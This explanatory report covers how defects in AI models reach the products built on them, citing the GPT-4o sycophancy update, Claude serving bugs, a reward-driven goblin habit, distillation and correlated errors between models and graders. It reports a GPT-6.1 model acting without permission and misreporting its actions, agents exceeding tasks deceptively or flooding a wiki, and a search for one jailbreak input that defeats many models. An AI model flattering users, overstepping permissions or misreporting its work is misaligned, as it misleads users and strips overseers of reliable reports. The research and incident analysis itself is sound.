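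The judge refused to order a sale of Chrome. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal agreements, and that much of its success came from having a better search engine. The law requires stronger evidence than this before a court breaks up a company. He also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", because Chrome depends on Google for signing in, storing data, security and updates. He feared that a sale would make Chrome worse, along with Chromium and the products built on it.

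That last point supports Google's claim that the project needs its money and engineers. A sale would still have left every downstream browser dependent on a single owner, which might have had less interest in advertising but would have had the same power to remove features.

Both sides have appealed. The plaintiffs' notices in February 2026, which Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) covered, left open whether they would again seek a sale of Chrome. A footnote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) confirms that they do not challenge the ruling on the sale. The advocacy group Public Knowledge still wants a sale, according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026), but it is not a party to the case, and an appeals court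 is unlikely to order something the plaintiffs no longer request.

The plaintiffs do want a ban on Google's payments for search traffic. Mehta had allowed Google to keep paying, as long as the deals were not exclusive, partly because he worried that small browser makers would suffer without the money. Mozilla, for example, gets most of its income from its search deal with Google. A ban might help other search engines, but it could also weaken Mozilla, which develops Gecko.

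Google and the Justice Department asked the appeals court to hear their arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google seems likely to keep Chrome and Chromium whatever the court decides about the payments.

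## How a defect in one AI model reaches the products built on it

Google gave other browser makers years of notice before it removed Manifest V2. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because it expected the change to be subtle. Within days it was clear that the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. That August, Anthropic's Claude models began to give worse answers because of faults in the software that ran them, though the models themselves had not changed.

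A company that builds on a model can protect itself from a bad update much more easily than from a fault in the provider's servers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT's users on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered people but also encouraged their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

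The cause was in the training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them in several ways and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked useful when tested alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

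The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But no test measured flattery, and users' approval was a poor check because the model had learned to give answers that users approve of. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

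ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not publish the share of conversations affected, but the update had reached all of ChatGPT by Friday, so it probably affected most conversations that used GPT-4o that weekend. The rollback reached free users before paying ones (The Decoder, 2025). The effect on other companies' products is less clear, because OpenAI's two accounts discuss only ChatGPT. A product that called a dated version of GPT-4o kept that version. But OpenAI also offered developers the model name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using, so a product that used that name could have changed without its maker doing anything.

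### The Claude serving bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in serving, which means running a trained model for customers.

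From 5 August, the first defect sent some ordinary requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a version, still in preparation, that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent.

The share of people affected was higher than the share of requests, because each person sends many requests. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about 30 percent had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If one request in 100 goes to the wrong server at random, someone who sends 36 has a 30 percent chance of being affected at least once. Here, a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so the errors were not fully random and some people got many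 bad answers in a row.

The second bug was a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, based on probabilities. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so Thai characters could appear in the middle of an English answer.

The third bug could remove the best token from the list. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The result was sometimes completely wrong because of a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this flaw. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the problem it was for. After that, the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

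| Bug | Models | Where it appeared | Began | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own services (up to 16% of requests), Bedrock (up to 0.18%), Vertex AI (under 0.0004%) | 5 August | 4 to 18 September |
| Nonsense tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own services | 25 August | By 2 September |
| Missing tokens | Haiku 3.5, probably some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own services | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September |

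Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the usual ones and did not start to investigate until late in the month. Its tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, which created what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

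*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, listed the server bug as resolved on 9 September, but the fix did not fully reach Bedrock until 18 September, two weeks after Anthropic first released it. That delay resembles the patch gap in browsers, though it affected very few requests.

The OpenAI fault reached nearly everyone and lasted about five days, while Anthropic's server bug lasted a month and at first reached fewer than one request in 100. A fault that affects only a few requests does less harm each day but is much harder to notice.

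### A fault in the product: Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, people again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. This time, the model and the servers were working normally.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers. On 26 March, it introduced a bug while trying to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but it kept deleting it on every turn. As a result, the model kept working but lost the reasons for its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

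The last change was an instruction to keep answers short. It went out on 16 April after several weeks of testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

These faults affected Claude Code, the office agent Cowork and the Agent SDK, which other developers use to build agents. They did not affect companies that sent requests directly to the model.

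### What limits the spread

Using a dated version of a model protects a product from a bad update like GPT-4o's. It did not protect products from the Claude serving bugs, because the dated version of Sonnet 4 ran on the same misconfigured servers. A dated version also keeps its old defects, just as a year-old copy of Chromium in an application does. A provider may also redirect requests for a dated version to a newer one. According to Nanonets, an AI software company, Google did this in May 2025 with a dated preview of its Gemini model.

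Separate serving systems limited the effects of the Claude bugs. A company that used Claude through Bedrock or Vertex AI avoided two of the three bugs and saw little of the third. But every additional system creates new places for bugs, which is the same trade-off as in the earlier example of two groups of products. InfoQ reported that Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether using three kinds of chip was worth it for Anthropic. Separate serving systems don't help against a behaviour that the model learned in training, since every copy of the model has it.

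The maker of a product can also add its own instructions and filters. OpenAI first responded to the flattery with an instruction, and any company that built on GPT-4o could have written a similar one. How well a filter works depends on the defect. A simple program can detect Thai characters in an English answer and have the model try again. Flattery is much harder to catch, because any one flattering answer may look reasonable. An instruction meant to correct one problem can also cause another, as in the Claude Code case.

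### Repairing a trained behaviour

The serving bugs were ordinary code flaws. Once Anthropic's engineers found the routing error, they could correct the faulty code, as Google's engineers did with V8's sorting code. Ordinary tests can then check the repair. The software developer Mike Hearn criticised Anthropic for apparently having no unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of code) for the compiler bug.

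A behaviour learned in training comes from a very large number of parameters acting together, so there is no single faulty line of code to correct. Changing the parameters to remove one behaviour may affect others. Developers can measure how often the behaviour appears after a repair, but they usually can't prove that it is gone.

OpenAI's response in April 2025 was faster than a typical browser update, and people didn't have to install or restart anything to receive it. But OpenAI withdrew the update instead of repairing it, so the rollback also removed changes meant to improve how the model used memory and recent information. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that experts saw no easy fix for the underlying tendency to please.

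A habit trained into one model can return in later ones. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The increase continued with later models. OpenAI eventually traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. The scoring system used to train that personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

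During training, as mentions of goblins became more common in answers with the Nerdy personality, they increased in nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI also reuses some of a model's answers as training material, so the model could learn from goblin mentions in one round to produce more in the next.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the faulty score and filtered mentions of creatures out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, telling the model to avoid mentioning them. It also published a command for users who wanted the goblin mentions back.

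Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, yet OpenAI still took several months to find their cause. A habit such as giving slightly overconfident medical advice would be harder to measure and could return in the same way.

### Inheritance through distillation

A defect can also pass to another company's model through distillation, in which a developer gives many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its R1 model. Other developers have trained open-weight models from five companies on answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.5.

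A student model trained on a teacher model's answers may learn defects in those answers along with useful skills. If the teacher's developer later corrects a defect, the correction does not reach the student. Brave's developers can copy a repair from Chromium, but the student's developer would have to notice the defect and train the model again.

Reading a teacher model's answers before training a student model on them may not be enough to catch a defect. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a model made to prefer owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This happened only when both had started as the same model, so the risk should be lower when, for example, a Llama model is trained on R1's answers.

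Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether distillation makes different models vulnerable to the same attacks. For each of a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, they searched for an input that would make as many models as possible comply. They set aside the models that complied, searched for an input that worked on the rest, and continued until they had defeated the whole pool. The fewer distinct inputs they needed, the more the models' weaknesses overlap. For a pool of eight models, the number ranges from one, if they all share a weakness, to eight, if each has to be attacked separately.

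| Pool | Before distillation | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

The figures are averages over 100 requests. An attacker who settled for half of the larger pool needed about 2 inputs before distillation and 1.5 after the first round.

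A lower number of inputs doesn't always mean that the models' weaknesses are more alike. If training makes every model weaker, each input will defeat more of them by chance, and a model that complies with the plain request needs no special input. The study offers some evidence on whether weaker models explain the lower number. In a pool of ten small models, the number of inputs needed to defeat 85 percent of the pool fell by 15 percent, while the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3 percent. A simpler experiment used twenty programs that recognise handwritten digits. After they learned from one teacher, an attacker needed fewer inputs to fool most of them, although each was about as hard to fool as before.

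So the overlap probably increased. It is less certain that the shared teacher caused the increase, because the language-model tests compared the same models before and after training. A third pool, in which every model had a different teacher, would help separate the effect of a shared teacher from that of extra training. The larger pool also kept much of its variety, since defeating all eight models still took about four inputs on average.

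### When the products are agents

When GPT-4o encouraged someone to act on impulse, that person still had to decide whether to do it. An agent can send a message or delete a file itself, before anyone has read its reasoning.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had become worse in two ways that matter for agents. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when other measures looked good. It appears to have done so here, and no product inherited the defect.

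However, tests don't catch everything. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. The catalogue collects known cases, so it can't show how often agents behave this way.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an incident involving many agents at once. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for ten years. Agents built on the same model can evidently repeat the same unwanted behaviour on a large scale. If the agents on the wiki were also responding to one another's posts, the incident was partly a cascade. The damage was small because the target was an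 old wiki.

### What a catastrophe would require

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the first failure in a catastrophe from its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover, and argues that each step needs its own evidence. For a defect shared by many agents, this means asking what would trigger the defect in the agents at the same time, whether anything could take over their work, and how long recovery would take.

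Without a common trigger, a shared defect produces scattered mistakes. Suppose agents built on one model carry out ten million tasks a day, and the defect causes a bad action in one task in 10,000. That makes 1,000 bad actions a day, at different places and times, and people can deal with most of them separately. If some event raises the rate to one in ten for an hour, the agents take about 42,000 bad actions in that hour, as many as in six weeks at the usual rate.

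A faulty update could be such a trigger. The GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT in about a day. A gradual release reduces this risk, and after the Claude Code faults Anthropic promised gradual releases for changes that might make its product less capable. A text that many agents read on the same day could also be a trigger, but the evidence for this is weaker. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues showed that one input can defeat several models, but they prepared each input for a particular request and gave it directly to the models. Real agents have different tasks, instructions and permissions, so many of them would probably not react to the same text.

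During the Claude serving bugs, companies had a good fallback because the same model worked almost normally on Bedrock and Vertex AI. If the defect were in the model itself, a company would need another model or people who can still do the work. A second model is a weaker fallback if it learned from the first, or if separately trained models tend to make the same mistakes (the subject of the next section). The company must also notice the problem before it can switch.

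Recovery has been slow mainly because faults take time to notice and understand. A provider can quickly stop a model on its own servers, but restoring normal service can go wrong. In one outage, OpenAI removed a faulty configuration, and an automatic system then put it back. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. Repairing a model also doesn't undo what agents built on it have already done, such as making payments or deleting files.

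Users' complaints helped expose the faulty GPT-4o update, the serving bugs and the Claude Code faults. Complaints are less likely to expose a defect if the agent gives its user a false account of its actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. A defect would be more dangerous if it rarely appeared in tests, affected agents with access to money or important systems, and led them to hide their mistakes.

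Discovering a defect also depends on what providers disclose. OpenAI did not tell the public about the wiki posts until outside researchers had published their report. According to Fortune (2026), no US law required OpenAI to disclose them, though the EU's AI Act may have. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI, but a report to a regulator may not reach the companies whose products use the same model.

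## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A company that finds a defect in its AI model can switch to another developer's model. It can also run two models and have one check the other. Both plans assume that the second model will usually be right where the first is wrong. If models from different developers tend to fail on the same questions, they have a common failure mode even when they share no code or servers.

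Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s, on programs that people had written.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The programs run side by side, and the system accepts the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

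Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

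Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. One part of the task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the student with the most experience in this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

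Knight and Leveson offered two main explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original conclusion covered only one small program, and it left open that several versions could be better than one, though not by as much as independence would predict.

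Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected.

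The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too big if the points form an obtuse triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 programs averaged only about 173. Voting helped much less with the circle mistake, because a vote fails whenever two of the three programs are wrong on the same input. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs.

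### How often language models share a wrong answer

Most AI products answer questions rather than produce programs that engineers can run a million times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of the mistakes models make on questions. It uses results from two public leaderboards that give many models the same multiple-choice tests: Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

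Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. So Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

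The rate of agreement expected from random guessing differs because HELM's questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than they would have by guessing randomly, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM.

Kim and colleagues also found that on Hugging Face, pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. On HELM, pairs from the same company agreed only about 2 points more often.

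More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, even when they had different makers and designs. If both models in a pair are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts 5 points more agreement on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more on HELM. This makes a reliable backup harder to find, because the models a company would most like to combine are also the ones whose remaining errors overlap most.

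Some pairs of models made suspiciously similar mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for variety would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

The comparison with random guessing exaggerates how alike the models are, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who don't know the capital of Australia mostly say Sydney, even if they haven't copied each other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this.

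The tests also contain errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models on one of these tests, MMLU-Pro, and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions are too rare to explain the overall pattern, but they are a reason to be careful with the most striking examples of agreement.

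### When one model grades another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. If the two models share mistakes, the grader will mark some wrong answers as right.

Suppose a model grades two others, one weaker and one stronger than itself, on 100 questions. It uses its own answers as the key, and 80 of them are right. The weaker model gets 60 right, all among the grader's 80, so both are wrong on 20 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, the weaker model gets credit for 12 wrong answers and scores 72. The stronger model gets 90 right, including the grader's 80. It loses credit for the 10 it got right and the grader got wrong, but at the same 60 percent rate it gets credit for 6 of its 10 wrong answers and scores 86. The measured gap between the two models is 14 points, while the real gap is 30.

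When Kim and colleagues used leaderboard models as graders, each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied a different kind of grader, one that reads a written answer and decides whether it is correct. To measure how alike two models are, they used a score called CAPA:

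κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would, and identical, fully confident models score 1. For example, two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree about 81.3 percent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90 percent of the time, their score is about 0.46. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

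In one study, nine AI models graded answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the graded models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51. A grader from another company is therefore impartial only if it also makes different mistakes from the models it grades.

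Differences between models can also be useful in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in a task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, which was higher than the smaller models' average of 79.2 percent. The larger models improved more when their mistakes had initially differed from those of the smaller models, probably because each had learned things that the other hadn't.

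Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues had, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The worry is that as models improve, people will find their work harder to check and leave more of the checking to other models, while those models become worse at detecting each other's errors.

### Similar models or hard questions?

Nikhil Garg, who worked on the leaderboard comparison, later co-wrote a paper challenging it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that models may seem alike only because some questions are hard for everyone.

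Two unrelated models can seem to have a lot in common just because some test questions are harder than others for both. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and each model is right on 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 60 percent. Someone who knows only that overall figure would expect the models to be both right or both wrong on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, of questions. The actual figure is 82 percent on the easy questions and 58 percent on the hard ones, or 70 percent overall.

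To allow for this, Jo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates the chance that model *j* is right on item *i* as

Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how well the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method can also learn that a particular wrong option is tempting. Any agreement that remains after this adjustment is a possible sign that the models themselves are alike.

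In their first experiment, they applied the method to the same two leaderboards. Without accounting for item difficulty, they found strong excess agreement, much as the earlier studies had. When they included difficulty, most of the excess disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. This result makes it hard to accept Goel and colleagues' conclusion that difficulty was not an important factor, which they based on similarity rising only a little on harder questions.

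The second experiment showed how the adjustment can mislead. The OpenAI models in HELM probably share much of their design and training, but when Jo and colleagues analyzed them alone, they looked unrelated after the adjustment. Their similarity gradually appeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

This happens because the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the group fails a question, the method rates it as hard. The method can identify a question as hard only for OpenAI's models if other models answer it correctly.

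The researchers confirmed this with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty programs of one type, called random forests, seemed independent of each other when the researchers studied only that type. Their similarity appeared when the researchers added other types of program and 25 artificial ones that made mistakes at random.

The two experiments are inconclusive for HELM. Its models may be no more alike than the questions alone would make them, or they may all be so alike that the data can't reveal it. Jo and colleagues consider the second possibility plausible because HELM's models come from a narrower range of developers than Hugging Face's. In the more varied Hugging Face data, some similarity remains, with models grouping by developer and family in ways that differences in subject knowledge don't explain.

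Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain any amount of agreement between models. A better statistical method therefore won't settle on its own whether models make the same mistakes. Researchers also have to decide in advance what they will count as difficulty.

A developer asking whether a different training method would produce more varied models needs to separate errors the models share because the questions are hard from errors they share because the models are similar. A hospital asking whether a second model will catch the first one's errors only needs to know how often both make the same mistake. If both give the same wrong dose, the patient is in the same danger whether or not the question was hard. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, that shared failures matter to the user whatever their cause. The correction by Jo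 and colleagues weakens the claim that AI companies are all building the same model, but it doesn't make a second model a better safeguard.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons are now old. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of screening job applicants with "the latest" models, which included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and a Claude Sonnet from October 2024. Goel and colleagues used graders from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards.

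The studies of newer models are smaller, but most reach similar conclusions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It used each model's habits, such as a preference for the first option, to estimate how often their wrong answers would match by chance, rather than assuming that all wrong answers were equally likely. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, too few to rule out chance.

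*The Future of Facts* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to check factual statements. On all three sets of statements, the two models made the same wrong judgement more often than chance would predict. Neither of these results accounts for question difficulty, so they don't answer the objection by Jo and colleagues.

Some evidence also suggests that two strong models can have different weak points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far several models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Most of the models did badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini, which did best overall, had a correlation of only 0.12. These correlations measure whether the models had trouble with the same tasks, not whether they made the same mistakes.

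### Three models forecasting the same events

Averaging many people's forecasts often works better than relying on one person's, so forecasting is a natural use for several models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error was its predicted probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

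The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

High correlation removes most of the benefit of averaging. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, the variance of their average error, compared with that of a single forecast, is

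(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging three independent forecasts leaves 33 percent of the variance of a single forecast. With a correlation of r = 0.77 between forecasts, it leaves 85 percent. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring this below 77 percent.

Spiro goes too far in calling the three models a single oracle with noise. Every model's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome, which alone makes the errors similar. If two forecasters both give each toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors match perfectly, although neither has misjudged anything. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from events nobody could have predicted. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison may not be fair.

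Spiro also tested whether people had started to copy the models' mistakes. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each, he compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' predictions, but they had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models.

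This result is weak evidence about whether people copy AI forecasts today. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It covered the first months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have relied on it much. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy the models, because their own forecasts were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models.

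### Learning from the same data

Different AI models probably make the same mistakes partly because developers train them on much of the same text. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical paper from November, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how far a developer can avoid shared mistakes with only one set of data.

It considers several firms that each use a learned rule to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to offer a loan. For a given applicant, let q be the chance that a rule trained on a fresh set of data gets the decision wrong. If k firms train on k separate sets, the chance that all of them are wrong is q^k. With q = 0.1 and three firms, that chance is one in a thousand.

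If the models all train on the same data, whether they make the same mistakes depends on where the errors come from. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples. When this randomness causes an error, training again with a different random start can fix it. The paper shows that this works well for stable methods, which nearly always produce the same rule from the same random start, even when the data differ. Since the data hardly affect the rule, most errors must come from the random start, and each new run is another chance to avoid them.

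When the data cause the error, more training runs don't help. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group of people who are good borrowers but look unusual on paper. A random set of 1,000 past applicants has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody from that group. Every rule trained on that set may then reject such people, however many firms there are. With 5,000 past applicants, the chance falls to 0.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, only more data can fix this.

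The theory is about simple classifiers, and nobody can calculate q for a chatbot. But one experiment suggests that language models' shared errors don't come mainly from the random start. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges that had the same base model and further training but different random starts. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Retraining a model with a new random start therefore seems a poor substitute for using a different model.

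Large developers can't easily apply the theory by using separate data, because they all draw on the same public internet. Training a model on another model's answers makes the problem worse and may also give both models the same security weaknesses (see the section on model defects).

### Using several models as a safeguard

A second model is still good protection against faults specific to one company. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter people did not change Claude, and Anthropic's faulty servers did not affect ChatGPT. Even a large number of models may not protect against errors that many of them share.

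*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right on more than 99 percent of questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but majority voting did not always select it.

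Similar models can also outvote better ones. In one test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a panel of AI judges reached the wrong majority verdict 319 times. In 150 of those cases, removing one group of similar judges would have made the verdict correct. To do this in practice, a company would have to identify which group to remove without knowing the right answer.

A model's brand is a weak guide to how it fails, so choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen model made more similar errors when checking facts than two Qwen models of different sizes. The most useful pairs combined a model that was slow to reach a verdict with one that was quick to do so. The study covered only six arrangements, so these results may not hold elsewhere.

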